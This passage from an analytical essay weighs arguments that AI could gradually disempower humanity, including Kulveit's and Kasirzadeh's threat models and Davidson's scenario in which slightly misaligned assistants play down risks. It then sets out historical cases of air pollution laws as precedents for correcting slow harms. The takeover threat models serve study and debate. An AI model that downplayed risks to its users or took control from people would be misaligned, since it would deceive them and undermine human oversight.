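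### Why noticing might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is far from certain that humans would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, because pressure on one system spreads to the others. If voters want the state to protect jobs, for example, companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to oppose this, and as they grow richer they can spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they replace more workers and grow richer still.

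In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an essay about arguments over the paper, Kulveit describes how people answer a problem in one system by relying on another to fix it. When told that automation will weaken workers, they reply that the state will redistribute. When told that the state will no longer depend on its citizens, they reply that democratic culture will restrain it, and when told that AI may come to shape that culture, they suggest an economic or political remedy. Each reply is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture have served people partly because they depended on people, and AI weakens that dependence in all three at once.

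Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once in only one case in a thousand, but if the same thing disables all three, that could happen in nearly one case in ten.

The links between systems can also help, though. A democracy can tax companies, limit their political spending and fund independent media, and each of those makes the others easier to defend. Kulveit and colleagues accept that economies, states and cultures start out fairly well aligned with human interests, so they need to explain why the links would mostly spread damage. They point to competition, because a company or country that accepts some disadvantage to keep humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't. They leave open how strong that pressure would be, which is an empirical question. They suggest ways to slow the process but say that nobody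 has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### A crisis that comes too late

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, proposes an accumulative hypothesis in which damage also builds slowly, but a triggering event then causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights have been building up. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and years of deepfakes have left them too distrustful to cooperate to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to mount a joint response, and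 regional conflicts grow into wars.

A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout. In Kasirzadeh's model, accumulated damage reduces a society's capacity to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to instability than to prompt repair.

In both theories, the means of correction weaken and a focusing event can't be counted on to prompt correction, though for different reasons. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an enormous one occurs, but only when governments can no longer make use of it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that may never produce one, because people can lose influence without anything breaking down.

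Some researchers treat the risks described by Kasirzadeh and Kulveit as one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in terms of Kasirzadeh's triggering event, then illustrates it with Kulveit's path from lost jobs to lost autonomy. Combining them is convenient for a catalogue of risks, but it obscures a practical choice. A government that expects a crash should stockpile supplies, harden its power grid and rehearse its response, while one that expects a quiet decline should find a way to measure it.

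Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. This explains why a shock would spread, but not why recovery would be impossible, and most economies did recover from the pandemic. Kasirzadeh's practical proposal, which doesn't depend on settling this question, is a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

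Job losses could themselves be a visible crisis. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a formal model of firms that employ humans, AI or both, finds that displacement can be smooth or sudden. Firms that employ both can reduce their human share gradually as AI improves. But if firms are already either all-human or all-machine, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the all-human ones.

Suppose human firms charge $100 for a report, while machine firms charge $130 but cut their price by 10% a year. For two years the human firms keep their customers. In the third year the machine firms charge about $95, and the human firms close. Job statistics would have shown no decline beforehand, but the closures would be obvious. Real customers switch more gradually. Still, a sudden collapse might be easier to correct than a gradual one, since millions of people would lose their jobs at the same time and could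 still vote.

### Owners, voters and taxes

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that humans may stop earning wages but argues that they would not lose economic power as a result. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, because AI workers are easy to copy. Governments could tax any wages above that cost at more than 50% and give the money to people.

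This exposes a gap in the original argument. For lost wages to become lost economic power, AI systems must either own property themselves or manage their owners' property in ways that don't serve the owners. AI ownership of property may not be far-fetched. In the debate under *Gradual disempowerment*, one of its co-authors listed withholding legal rights from AI as the most important safeguard, but expected it to fail first because societies might grant those rights before they had good reason to trust the systems.

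The other weakness in Davidson's answer is that share ownership and taxes work only as long as a government enforces them. Wages depend on the state as well, but a worker who loses all her savings can earn more, whereas someone who lives entirely on dividends or public payments cannot. Legal title is also different from control. Britain's taxes, for example, are collected in the King's name, but he has no say in how the money is spent.

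Davidson also acknowledges that only a small fraction of people would own much capital. Shareholders might keep their influence while everyone else relied on taxes, and therefore on voting.

Voters would have strong reasons to act if things got bad enough. A critic in the same debate asked what would stop a politician from winning on the slogan "everyone is starving while we build gold statues in favor of AI gods". It is hard to imagine that slogan losing in a working democracy, so this is a good objection to the idea that humans would slide peacefully into starvation. It is much weaker against relative disempowerment, in which nobody is starving and politicians lack such an obvious grievance to campaign on.

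### A loyal AI for each person

If researchers learn to build AI that reliably does what its user wants, everyone could have a truthful adviser. It could warn them that they were losing influence, represent their political interests and help them coordinate. This would remove one of the obstacles Olson described, because an AI could read up on a $10 harm in seconds. People would still be tempted to free-ride, and a loyal assistant might advise its user to let others pay for the campaign. But assistants could negotiate a deal in which each victim contributes only if enough others do.

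Kulveit replies that people who make this argument picture the AI as their personal representative, running in the garage. The most capable systems are more likely to come from powerful companies and governments, which will influence whose interests the systems serve. Before individuals could have equally capable AI that is loyal only to them, they would have to gain a lot of power that bureaucracies and corporations hold now. By then, weaker AI systems would already have changed those institutions.

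In a discussion of *Gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Steven Byrnes raised another difficulty, which he half-jokingly called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI that gives people what they want won't make them wiser, because people often want things that conflict. Someone may want a secure future and also want not to question a cherished belief. An assistant that respects the second wish is still doing as its user asks, even if the user ends up worse off. Developers could train assistants to favour the wishes that people would endorse after reflection, but the developers would then decide what counts as reflection, which would leave users with less control.

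One counterargument is that people who ignore good advice would lose influence only once. If just 1% of people listened to truthful AI, they could still protect their share of the future, and humanity as a whole would not have lost control. This may be reassuring about whether human influence would survive, but it offers very little to the other 99%, or to anyone who hopes a majority will vote to correct a harm.

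### A few people or nobody

Davidson thinks power is much more likely to pass to a few humans than to AI. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would see their own disempowerment coming, and they would be few enough to agree on how to prevent it. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power, even though AI does what its developers intend, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

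The small-group argument is strong, and Olson's theory supports it. But leaders often listen to bad advisers and may knowingly trade away the future. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and rivals who refused such bargains could fall behind. Supporters of the paper also cite kings, who gradually became figureheads while governments kept acting in their name. That precedent partly counts against them, because English kings lost their power visibly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled abroad in 1688. People would notice if AI displaced today's leaders in a similar way.

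Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, as do several blocs of countries. People who hand more decisions to slightly misaligned AI get ahead of those who don't. They adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as the belief that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as anyone's, and they prefer assistants that play down the risks. Cautious people keep some control by investing their money, but they are a shrinking minority. Davidson found this case more convincing than expected, but still considered it only a possibility.

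Whether power passes to a few people or to nobody, most people lose the means to demand that a harm be corrected. But harm is easier to attribute to a small elite, because its members can be identified, and the remedies are more familiar, such as competition law and limits on executive power. A single score for human influence, like the one in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, would not distinguish a democracy from a world in which one family made every decision, because it does not measure how influence is distributed.

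### Time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this will happen quickly. They describe AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025) quotes them cautioning that calling AI normal does not understate its impact. A review in Jotwell explains that they distinguish invention, such as a new language model, from innovation, such as a legal research tool built on it, and diffusion, such as law firms widely adopting that tool. Diffusion is usually the slow part because it depends on how fast organisations can change.

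In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their essay, Narayanan predicts that the transformation will take decades and that for labour "everything will change yet mostly stay the same". Narayanan advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. If people keep most of their economic importance throughout, the process described in Kulveit's third claim never begins.

A slower decline gives a society only a somewhat better chance of noticing in time. The statistician who needed about eleven annual figures to confirm a 1% yearly decline would need about seventeen if the decline were half as fast. By then, the loss would still be about 8 points, compared with 10 at the faster rate.

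Slow diffusion is also weak evidence about where the process ends. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which argues for keeping AI under Western control, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer "this is continuous with past technologies" from "impacts arrive gradually" without showing that it follows. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that people turned to work that used their brains when machines replaced muscle power, and that it is not clear what they will turn to if machines replace brain power as well. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that people will specify and supervise what AI does, but this will provide work only as long as human supervisors add something.

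Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay in April 2025, and AI's abilities and use have grown very fast since. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they acknowledge that the social effects of powerful technologies are hard to predict. AI companions and chatbot-related psychosis surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. That record supports their preference for resilience over plans that depend on a forecast, but it also means institutions may spend some of their extra time preparing for the wrong harm.

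### Resistance, and when it works

Gradual disempowerment happens smoothly only if people put up with it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for describing feedback that makes the damage worse but leaving out feedback that would limit it. People interpret what is happening to them and organise in response. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's control of its economy could both slow or redirect the process, which makes it less plausible that disempowerment would follow the same course everywhere.

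Jedlička suggests that fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity". If that is right, the public may react too early and too violently instead of not at all. People whose livelihoods depend on AI could also form a bloc to defend it against those it has displaced.

This is a serious objection to any account in which the public just watches. But the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes also work through implicit control, which AI may erode. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 by refusing to write, at a time when studios still needed writers. The same strike would achieve much less against a studio that no longer needed them.

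Davidson draws the opposite conclusion about timing. He argues that most of the work should wait until the process has started, because it will be gradual and people will by then understand it much better and have more capable AI to help them respond. That is good advice if people learn about the problem faster than they lose the power to correct it. The example of the taxed machines suggests how waiting could go wrong. The clearest evidence that a government no longer needs its workers would be that it could ignore a general strike, and by then the workers would already have lost that leverage.

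## Historical cases: air pollution laws that followed disasters

Parliament could have cleaned London's air long before it did. It passed a smoke law for the capital in 1853, but winter fogs kept killing people for another century, and the Clean Air Act came only in 1956, after the smog of December 1952. In the United States, a deadly smog in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948 was followed by the Clean Air Act of 1970. Both are standard examples of a disaster that made a government act on pollution it had long tolerated. The strength of this evidence depends on how much each disaster added to what people already knew, and on how many other disasters led to no change.

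### London's ordinary fogs

The Acts of 1853 and 1856 covered factory furnaces, public baths and steamers on the Thames. Farran writes in *The Great London Smog of 1952* that the early laws led to few prosecutions because the smoke had to be "black", which was hard to prove, and factory owners could reply that most smoke came from houses. Household fires did produce more than half of the smoke in city air, according to Mosley in *Clearing the air*, and the laws did not cover them. Manufacturers only had to use the "best practicable means" of reducing smoke, which meant whatever they thought they could reasonably afford, and the fines were tiny.

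Governments were afraid to interfere with household fires because people loved them and coal was cheap. As late as 1946, heating a room continuously with coal cost about half as much as with gas or electricity. Most families rented their homes before 1945, and few landlords would pay to replace a fireplace.

Ignorance was not the main obstacle, since people knew well before 1952 that smoke was bad for the lungs and where it came from. Campaigners had been founding anti-smoke societies since the 1840s. By 1900 bronchitis was the most common cause of death in England and killed 50,000 to 70,000 people a year. In 1936 the barrister Charles Gandy proposed smokeless zones, which later became the core of the 1956 Act. But nobody could say how many of the bronchitis deaths were due to smoke.

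*London Fog* (Hanlon, 2018) has since estimated part of the toll. Nobody measured London's smoke consistently before the middle of the twentieth century, so Hanlon used fog as a stand-in. The still air that produces fog also traps smoke near the ground. The Registrar General's weekly reports gave the number of deaths and notes on each day's weather. Hanlon collected 4,539 of these reports from 1866 to 1965 (most of the 1940s are missing) and found 932 days of heavy fog. The study then compared deaths in the weeks around each fog with the number expected at that time of year, allowing for temperature and other weather.

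On average, a day of heavy fog raised deaths by 0.845% over four weeks. London had about 1,247 deaths a week, so each foggy day killed about 42 people. Over the whole period, fog killed about 39,000 people, or 0.7% of all who died. Hanlon also estimated the deaths using only weather conditions favourable to fog, in case heavy smoke had made fog more likely or observers had changed what they counted as fog. That gave about 30,000 deaths, or 0.54%, which is why the study's headline figure is "at least one out of every 200".

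The extra deaths were mostly from diseases of the lungs and heart, which suggests that the cause was smoke, rather than accidents in the fog or doctors being unable to reach patients. Heavy rain also disrupts travel and keeps people indoors, but it washes smoke out of the air, and its effect on deaths was roughly the opposite of fog's. Deaths stayed high for up to a year after the fogs, whereas they should have dipped if the fogs had only hastened deaths that were about to happen anyway. Hanlon puts these later extra deaths at about 78,000, though this figure is less certain than the 39,000.

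In the years up to 1939, deaths within four weeks of a fog were about as numerous as suicides and somewhat more numerous than smallpox deaths. Yet they had little effect on the law, perhaps partly because they were hard to notice. London had about 5,000 deaths in an average four weeks, and chance alone would make that total vary by about 70 (the square root of 5,000). An extra 42 deaths would not have stood out, even to someone who read the weather notes and death figures in the same weekly report. The percentage by which a foggy day raised deaths also stayed fairly stable over the century, so there was no sudden worsening to alarm people.

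A few fogs were bad enough to notice. According to Hanlon's summary of the research, the "Cattle Show Fog" of 1873 killed the Queen's prize bull. In 1880 the meteorologist Rollo Russell published a pamphlet about deaths in London's fogs. But fog came every winter and then cleared, and many people accepted smoke as a necessary part of prosperity.

### December 1952

From 5 to 9 December 1952, cold, still air trapped chimney smoke over London. *The Big Smoke* (Berridge and Taylor, 2005) contains recollections from people who lived through it. Donald Acheson, later the government's chief medical officer, was a junior doctor at the Middlesex Hospital and got lost on an errand 400 yards from the hospital. Patients gasping for breath filled the surgical wards and even the maternity wards. When the mortuary ran out of space, the hospital put bodies in the anatomy department's dissecting room.

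Most Londoners did not realise they were in a disaster. Roy Parker, who later wrote a history of the campaign for clean air, was a student at the time and mainly remembered stationary trains and a cancelled rugby match. His father, a locomotive driver with damaged lungs, struggled for breath that weekend but still insisted on cycling to work. Parker did not connect this with the smog, because all the men in the family had bad chests and London was used to fog. The newspapers reported on transport, sport, street crime and the deaths of prize cattle at the Smithfield Show. Undertakers did notice the effect of smog, and one speaker's father, who had worked for an undertaker, remembered that every winter smog brought overtime.

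The death toll from the London smog came out slowly. Six weeks after the smog, London's medical officer reported 445 extra deaths in one week. After ten weeks, the General Register Office estimated 4,000, the figure people quoted from then on. The public therefore learned of the disaster from a statistic, long after the air had cleared. This makes the smog an awkward example of a focusing event, which is supposed to be sudden and immediately obvious to everyone.

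The London smog of 1952 raised deaths enough to settle the question of cause. According to figures given in the House of Lords, which Farran quotes, weekly deaths in London rose from 945 to 2,484, with no sign of an epidemic. If 945 was normal, about 62% of the people who died in the week of the smog would not otherwise have died that week. This probability of causation is well above the 50% that a civil court would require. For the average foggy day in Hanlon's study, the same calculation gives less than 1%. People learned little about smoke from the 1952 smog that they had not already heard, but the harm was so concentrated that smoke became the obvious explanation.

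Deaths stayed high after the smog lifted. Between 21 December and the end of February, Greater London had 8,275 more deaths than in the same weeks a year earlier. The Ministry of Health suggested in 1954 that influenza was responsible, and counted no smog deaths after 20 December. Half a century later, epidemiologists checked whether influenza could have killed so many. In a London general practice with about 6,000 patients, 6% had caught influenza that winter, and the practice's records suggested that about 0.2% of influenza cases were fatal. For Greater London's 8.6 million people, that gives:

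8,600,000 × 0.06 × 0.002 ≈ 1,030 deaths

Other methods gave estimates of up to about 1,400. Influenza could explain all the extra deaths only if it had infected four times as many people and killed twice as large a share of them.

Adding the later deaths to the original count of 4,000 gives about 12,000, the figure historians now often use, or nearer 11,000 without the estimated influenza deaths. The larger toll is less certain because it uses a single earlier winter as its baseline and assumes that pollution caused all the excess deaths that influenza did not. Smoke levels also stayed above normal through January, so some of the deaths may be due to an ordinary smoky winter rather than the five days of smog. However, Hanlon's finding that deaths stayed high long after other fogs makes a delayed effect more plausible. Nobody had the larger estimate in the 1950s, so it played no part in the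 politics of the time.

### Why the government gave in

Ministers resisted at first. Iain Macleod, the minister of health, complained that "anyone would think fog had only started in London since I became Minister". Harold Macmillan, whose housing ministry was responsible for air pollution, spent months refusing to hold an inquiry.

Parker gives several reasons. Macmillan's priority was to build 300,000 houses, and only one civil servant in the ministry dealt with air pollution. The Conservatives feared voters would punish them for interfering with coal fires. There were also practical difficulties, since about 12 million household grates could not burn smokeless fuel and there was not enough of it. Officials hoped the problem would go away as diesel trains and nuclear power stations replaced coal.

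Macmillan agreed to an inquiry in May 1953. Mosley credits pressure from the public and the press. Parker thinks Macmillan changed his mind because another winter was coming, which might bring another smog, and because a group of Conservative MPs wanted Britain to depend less on coal, partly to weaken the miners' union. If Parker is right, the smog led to an inquiry partly because some MPs already wanted to reduce coal use for other reasons.

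Even then, Macmillan's ambitions were modest. In a memorandum written during the inquiry, in November 1953, he said, "We cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy". The government offered smog masks through the National Health Service, but they were made of loose cotton and would have done little against fine particles or gases.

The inquiry achieved much more than Macmillan seems to have wanted. The industrialist Sir Hugh Beaver chaired it, and its final report, in November 1954, dealt with everyday smoke as well as emergencies. The report blamed household fires for deaths from lung disease "year in and year out". In 1951 bronchitis killed 107.9 people per 100,000 in England, compared with 2.2 in Denmark, though some of that gap may reflect smoking habits or how doctors filled in death certificates. The committee put property damage and other economic costs at about £250 million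 a year. Its recommendations included smokeless zones and grants for new fireplaces, and it expected the full set of measures to reduce smoke by perhaps 80% within ten to fifteen years.

The smog led to an inquiry, which found that the chronic harm was worth correcting in its own right. Birkland's warning that a law passed after a disaster may neglect other dangers therefore does not fit this case well.

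The government still legislated only under pressure. Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative MP, introduced a private member's bill based on the Beaver report, and the National Smoke Abatement Society helped draft it. In the Commons debate of 4 February 1955, Nabarro read out a description of Londoners' diseased lungs that was about three centuries old (Hansard, 1955). He withdrew the bill when ministers promised one of their own, which turned out to be weaker.

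### The Act and the fall in smoke

The Clean Air Act became law on 5 July 1956. It banned dark smoke from chimneys and allowed councils to declare *smoke control areas*, where households could burn only smokeless fuels such as coke. When a household had to convert its fireplace, the owner or occupier paid 30% of the cost, the council another 30% and central government the rest.

Most of the compromises favoured industry. Factories had up to seven years to comply, and could argue that cleaner equipment was impracticable. The Act did not cover sulphur or diesel fumes, and some hospitals and other government buildings were immune from prosecution. People also evaded it. A book by a former manager of the King's Cross locomotive depot describes staff adding special briquettes to a fire to turn black smoke white when inspectors came.

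The biggest weakness was that councils did not have to declare smoke control areas. Many councils in the Midlands and the north struggled with the cost. Mining towns were especially reluctant, because miners received coal as part of their pay. Smokeless fuel also ran short. Much of it was coke left over from making gas out of coal, and the supply shrank when North Sea natural gas replaced coal gas. Some families who had converted their fireplaces to burn coke had to convert them again.

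In December 1962 another smog killed about 700 people in London, and the press and the BBC attacked the government for its slow progress. Parliament passed a second Act in 1968 to make reluctant councils submit plans. By 1970 only twelve of about 325 councils in the smokiest areas had finished introducing smoke controls. The controls did not cover all of London until 1980, or all of Greater Manchester until 1990.

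Smoke would have fallen without the UK Clean Air Act, but the Act sped up the decline, so it counts as societal correction in the strict sense. *The UK Clean Air Act, Black Smoke, and Infant Mortality* (Fukushima, 2021) covers 58 English towns and cities, excluding London, between 1957 and 1973. Simply comparing places with and without smoke control would be misleading, because they also differed in factors such as wealth and industry. But people burned far more coal in winter than in summer, so a ban on coal smoke should mainly affect winter air, and Fukushima found that it did. Smoke control areas accounted for 18% of the total fall in smoke. Extending control to a whole town also reduced winter infant deaths by about four or five per 1,000 births, when the average was 24.5.

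Fukushima, von Hinke and Sørensen (2024), in *The Long-Term Human Capital and Health Impacts of a Pollution Reduction Programme*, compared individual monitoring stations. Smoke declined inside and outside the control areas, but areas where controls were in operation had about 18% less smoke than they would have had otherwise. This local reduction matches the other 18% figure, which is a share of the total decline, only by coincidence.

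Gas and electricity do not account for all of the other 82% of the decline. Fukushima's estimate leaves out London, where councils moved fastest, and the effect of the Act's general ban on dark smoke. From 1964 the Act's grants also helped pay for gas and electric appliances, so the law sped up the switch to other fuels. By 1973 smoke control covered only about 35% of the land in the places Fukushima studied, and wider coverage would presumably have achieved more. The Act made a real difference, but at least outside London a good part of the decline probably came from cleaner fuels that people would have adopted anyway.

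### Donora

Donora was a town of about 14,000 people in a river valley south of Pittsburgh, with a steel mill and a zinc works owned by the same company. In the last days of October 1948, a layer of warm air trapped fumes from both plants in the valley. About 20 people died, or one in every 700 residents, and about 6,000 fell ill. London's death rate was about one in 2,150, based on the first count of 4,000 deaths there.

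Donora was in one respect an easier case for regulators than London, because most of its fumes came from plants owned by one company, whereas London's smoke came from millions of chimneys. But the company denied responsibility and settled the resulting lawsuits without admitting fault. The US Public Health Service investigated and concluded that no single substance had caused the illness, which it attributed to a mixture of pollutants and the weather.

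Americans already regarded smoke as a nuisance before 1948, and cities such as St Louis had restricted it. The Donora smog that year proved that polluted air could kill people within days. It did not show the effects of breathing ordinary city air for years, which were still in dispute at the national conference on air pollution ten years later.

The first federal law, the Air Pollution Control Act of 1955, provided $5 million a year for research and technical help and left control to the states. The Clean Air Act of 1963 gave grants to state and local agencies and let federal officials act against pollution that crossed state lines, though only after a slow series of conferences and hearings. Fukushima and colleagues describe the British Act as a model for the 1963 law. If so, Congress left out that Act's most important feature, its ban on chimney smoke.

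The 1970 Act was far stronger. It required national limits on the main pollutants, set deadlines for states to meet them, ordered a 90% cut in the main emissions from new cars and let citizens sue to enforce the law. The first limits, set in 1971, capped the annual average of airborne particles at 75 micrograms per cubic metre. London had averaged about 140 micrograms between 1951 and 1962, according to Hanlon's figures.

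Much had changed in the 22 years since Donora. New York had three serious smogs, in 1953, 1963 and 1966. A medical study estimated a year after the last one, which came over Thanksgiving, that it had killed 168 people. Cars had become a major source of pollution, affecting people in almost every city. In 1969 an oil spill fouled the beaches at Santa Barbara, California, and a polluted river caught fire in Cleveland. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent in the next election, competed to look tougher on pollution. Carmakers and other national companies also had reason to prefer one federal standard to many state ones.

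Donora is therefore a poor example of a disaster that forced a government to act. It helped start the research that later laws relied on, but the 1970 law owed at least as much to a broad environmental movement and an approaching election.

### Smogs that changed nothing

The smogs in Donora and in London in 1952 are famous because laws followed them, which makes disasters look more effective at prompting laws than they are. Other deadly smogs had little effect. About 60 people died in a smog in Belgium's Meuse valley in December 1930, but Belgium had no national air pollution law until 1964. London's 1948 smog lasted as long as the one in 1952, but it was less dense, seems to have killed fewer people, and had no comparable political consequences. Researchers did not publish an estimate of the deaths from New York's 1953 smog until 1962.

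In the winter of 1952–53, a few weeks after the smog, floods struck England's east coast and killed about 300 people. Parker points out that Macmillan responded quickly to the floods, even though they had killed far fewer people than the smog. Everyone could see that the flood victims had drowned, whereas most of those who died in the smog were elderly and might have seemed likely to die that winter anyway.

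In these cases, a deadly smog was not enough to produce a law. Finding out whether a disaster was necessary would require looking at places that cleaned their air without one. For Britain, we can still roughly guess what would have happened without the smog. During the passage of the 1956 Act, Lord Milner told the House of Lords that only 3,000 acres had become smokeless since the war, out of some 4 million acres in the smokiest areas. At that rate, making those areas smokeless would have taken more than 10,000 years. But North Sea gas production began in 1967 and would have displaced most coal fires in time. The smog may therefore have brought cleaner air forward by about a decade in places that acted early, and by much less in places that delayed.

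It is also hard to say why the 1952 smog led to legislation when earlier ones had not. London already had good death statistics when the 1948 smog struck, and campaigners had proposed smokeless zones, so these could not have been enough by themselves. The 1952 smog was deadlier, but by then Britain also had a Conservative government, with backbenchers who wanted to curb the miners' union. Comparing the two smogs cannot show which difference mattered more.

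## Historical cases: air pollution laws without a mass-death disaster

London acted on coal smoke after a smog killed thousands, but St Louis got rid of most of its smoke without such a disaster. The United States later removed lead from petrol and limited fine particles, although both did most of their damage too slowly for anyone to see it happening. The last three cases are the closest precedents for AI harms that never produce a disaster. But most of these campaigns had some other advantage, such as a nuisance everyone could see or a remedy people wanted for other reasons.

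### St Louis and Pittsburgh

St Louis first passed a law against smoke in 1867, but the air got dirtier as more people and factories arrived. According to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, national studies in the 1930s ranked the city's air as the worst in the country. Homes, factories and locomotives burned cheap, high-sulphur soft coal from southern Illinois. In 1932 researchers at Washington University kept guinea pigs in two rooms, one with filtered air and one with unfiltered city air. Eighteen months later, the filtered room had twice as many guinea pigs as the other. Despite this evidence of harm, people went on burning the same coal.

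In 1933 the Smoke Abatement League, a reform group, proposed that St. Louis use much less Illinois coal. The coal trade objected on behalf of 25,000 miners and 15,000 distributors. In 1937 the city compromised by requiring dealers to wash low-quality coal before selling it. The Missouri Department of Natural Resources notes that the new smoke commissioner, the engineer Raymond Tucker, had 13 inspectors. Dealers smuggled dirty coal across the Mississippi bridges, and Tucker soon concluded that the problem was the fuel, not how people burned it.

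On 28 November 1939, the smoke was so thick that the streetlights were on in the middle of the day. Wyss (2025) describes drivers struggling to see and parking attendants using flashlights. "Black Tuesday" was sudden and the whole city noticed it at once, so it resembles one of Birkland's focusing events, but people remembered it for the darkness, not for deaths. The publisher Joseph Pulitzer II had started a newspaper campaign against smoke two weeks earlier. Tucker already knew what he wanted to ban, so in Kingdon's terms the solution was ready before the policy window opened.

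St Louis aldermen passed a new law in April 1940 by 28 votes to 1, while hundreds of coal dealers and miners protested. Anyone who wanted to keep burning Illinois coal had to install an expensive mechanical stoker. Everyone else had to buy cleaner fuel, and the city arranged for trainloads of it to come from Arkansas. Illinois coal operators sued and called for a boycott of the city's goods. Tucker's armed inspectors sometimes shot at trucks carrying illegal coal.

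The next winter had seven days of bad smoke, compared with 30 the winter before. Weather may explain part of a one-year change, but coal smoke fell by 75% in five years, helped by diesel locomotives and natural gas. The costs fell hardest on the poor. Legal coal cost 10% to 30% more than the old kind, and Wyss reports in *Coal At Christmas Brightens* that the price of a 60-pound basket, the only quantity many poor families could afford, had doubled. Mayor Bernard Dickmann lost the 1941 election even though voters could see clear skies within months of the law taking effect, and he blamed the price of coal.

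Pittsburgh passed a similar law in 1941. Newspapers, women's clubs and the city's health director campaigned for it, while coal operators, miners and railways opposed it. The war delayed enforcement until 1946 for industry and 1947 for households. By then business leaders feared that smoke was driving companies away, and pipelines built for wartime oil were bringing natural gas from Texas. The share of Pittsburgh homes burning coal fell from about four in five in 1940 to about one in three in 1950. Mayor David Lawrence, who enforced the law, defeated a challenger who attacked its cost to working families, and stayed in office until 1959.

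In both cities, anyone could see the harm and trace it to a chimney. Many households also came to prefer gas heating to coal, because it spared them from shovelling fuel and carrying out ash. Even so, St Louis took 73 years to get from its first ordinance to one that worked.

### East Chicago and Gary

The coal dealers of St Louis fought in public and lost. In Gary, Indiana, the main polluter hardly had to fight at all.

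Crenson (1971), in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, compared Gary with neighbouring East Chicago. Both were steel towns with very dirty air, but East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949 and Gary did not pass one until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, whereas East Chicago had several large employers. For years US Steel took no clear public position on pollution in Gary. Its executives would agree that dirty air was bad but do nothing, so campaigners had no opponent to argue with. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue off the agenda. Local politicians did not raise it because they expected the company to object or feared for the town's jobs.

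This goes further than the usual account of how companies block laws. *Lukes on power* (2010) explains that political scientists such as Robert Dahl looked for power in decisions, where the powerful side is the one that wins. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that people also exercise power by making it harder to air a conflict publicly. The philosopher Steven Lukes later argued that the most effective use of power is to stop the conflict from arising. Gary is a good example of this because US Steel apparently did not need to lobby, bribe or threaten anyone.

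It is hard to prove why something did not happen. Gary's residents may have known about the smoke and reasonably decided that their jobs mattered more. Comparing Gary with East Chicago helps, since people there also depended on steel, but Gary was about three times as large and the towns may have differed in other ways. Crenson therefore also used interviews with civic leaders in 51 American cities. Pollution was less likely to have become an issue where leaders thought industry was powerful, even among cities with similarly dirty air. This makes the argument more convincing, though leaders' impressions are an imperfect measure of power.

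Industry in the region also sometimes exerted its influence more actively than Crenson's account suggests. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”* (2018) quotes a man named Weigand on the obstacles he faced at work. A company could call a councilman and mention that it might move its operation, and pollution rules would go unenforced. Such a call leaves almost no record, so a historian could easily conclude that no lobbying took place.

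Either way, Olson's theory understates the problem. It explains why many victims fail to organise against a few firms that fight hard, but in Gary the firm could prevail without fighting much. A government that relied on a few AI companies for jobs or tax revenue might likewise avoid an issue even if those companies never asked it to.

### Los Angeles

People in Los Angeles could see and feel their smog, but for years they blamed the wrong sources. On 26 July 1943 it was so bad that some residents suspected a Japanese gas attack. Officials blamed a factory that made an ingredient of synthetic rubber, but the smog continued after the factory closed temporarily. The *Los Angeles Times* then hired Raymond Tucker, who had cleaned up St Louis's air, to investigate. He reported in 1947 that the smog had many sources and recommended a single authority for the whole area. That year, after oil companies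 dropped their opposition, California passed a law allowing counties to create such authorities.

The new agency went after smoke and sulphur dioxide, the typical pollutants of a city that burned coal. But Los Angeles burned little coal, and people's eyes kept stinging. Around 1950 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, worked out that sunlight was making unburned petrol vapour react with nitrogen oxides to form ozone and other irritants. The vapour came from refineries and millions of cars. When he reproduced the reaction in the laboratory, the product damaged crops and cracked rubber just as the city's smog did.

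Scientists working for the oil industry disputed this for several years. Carmakers took longer to accept that exhaust was a problem they had to solve. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused them of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting to it.

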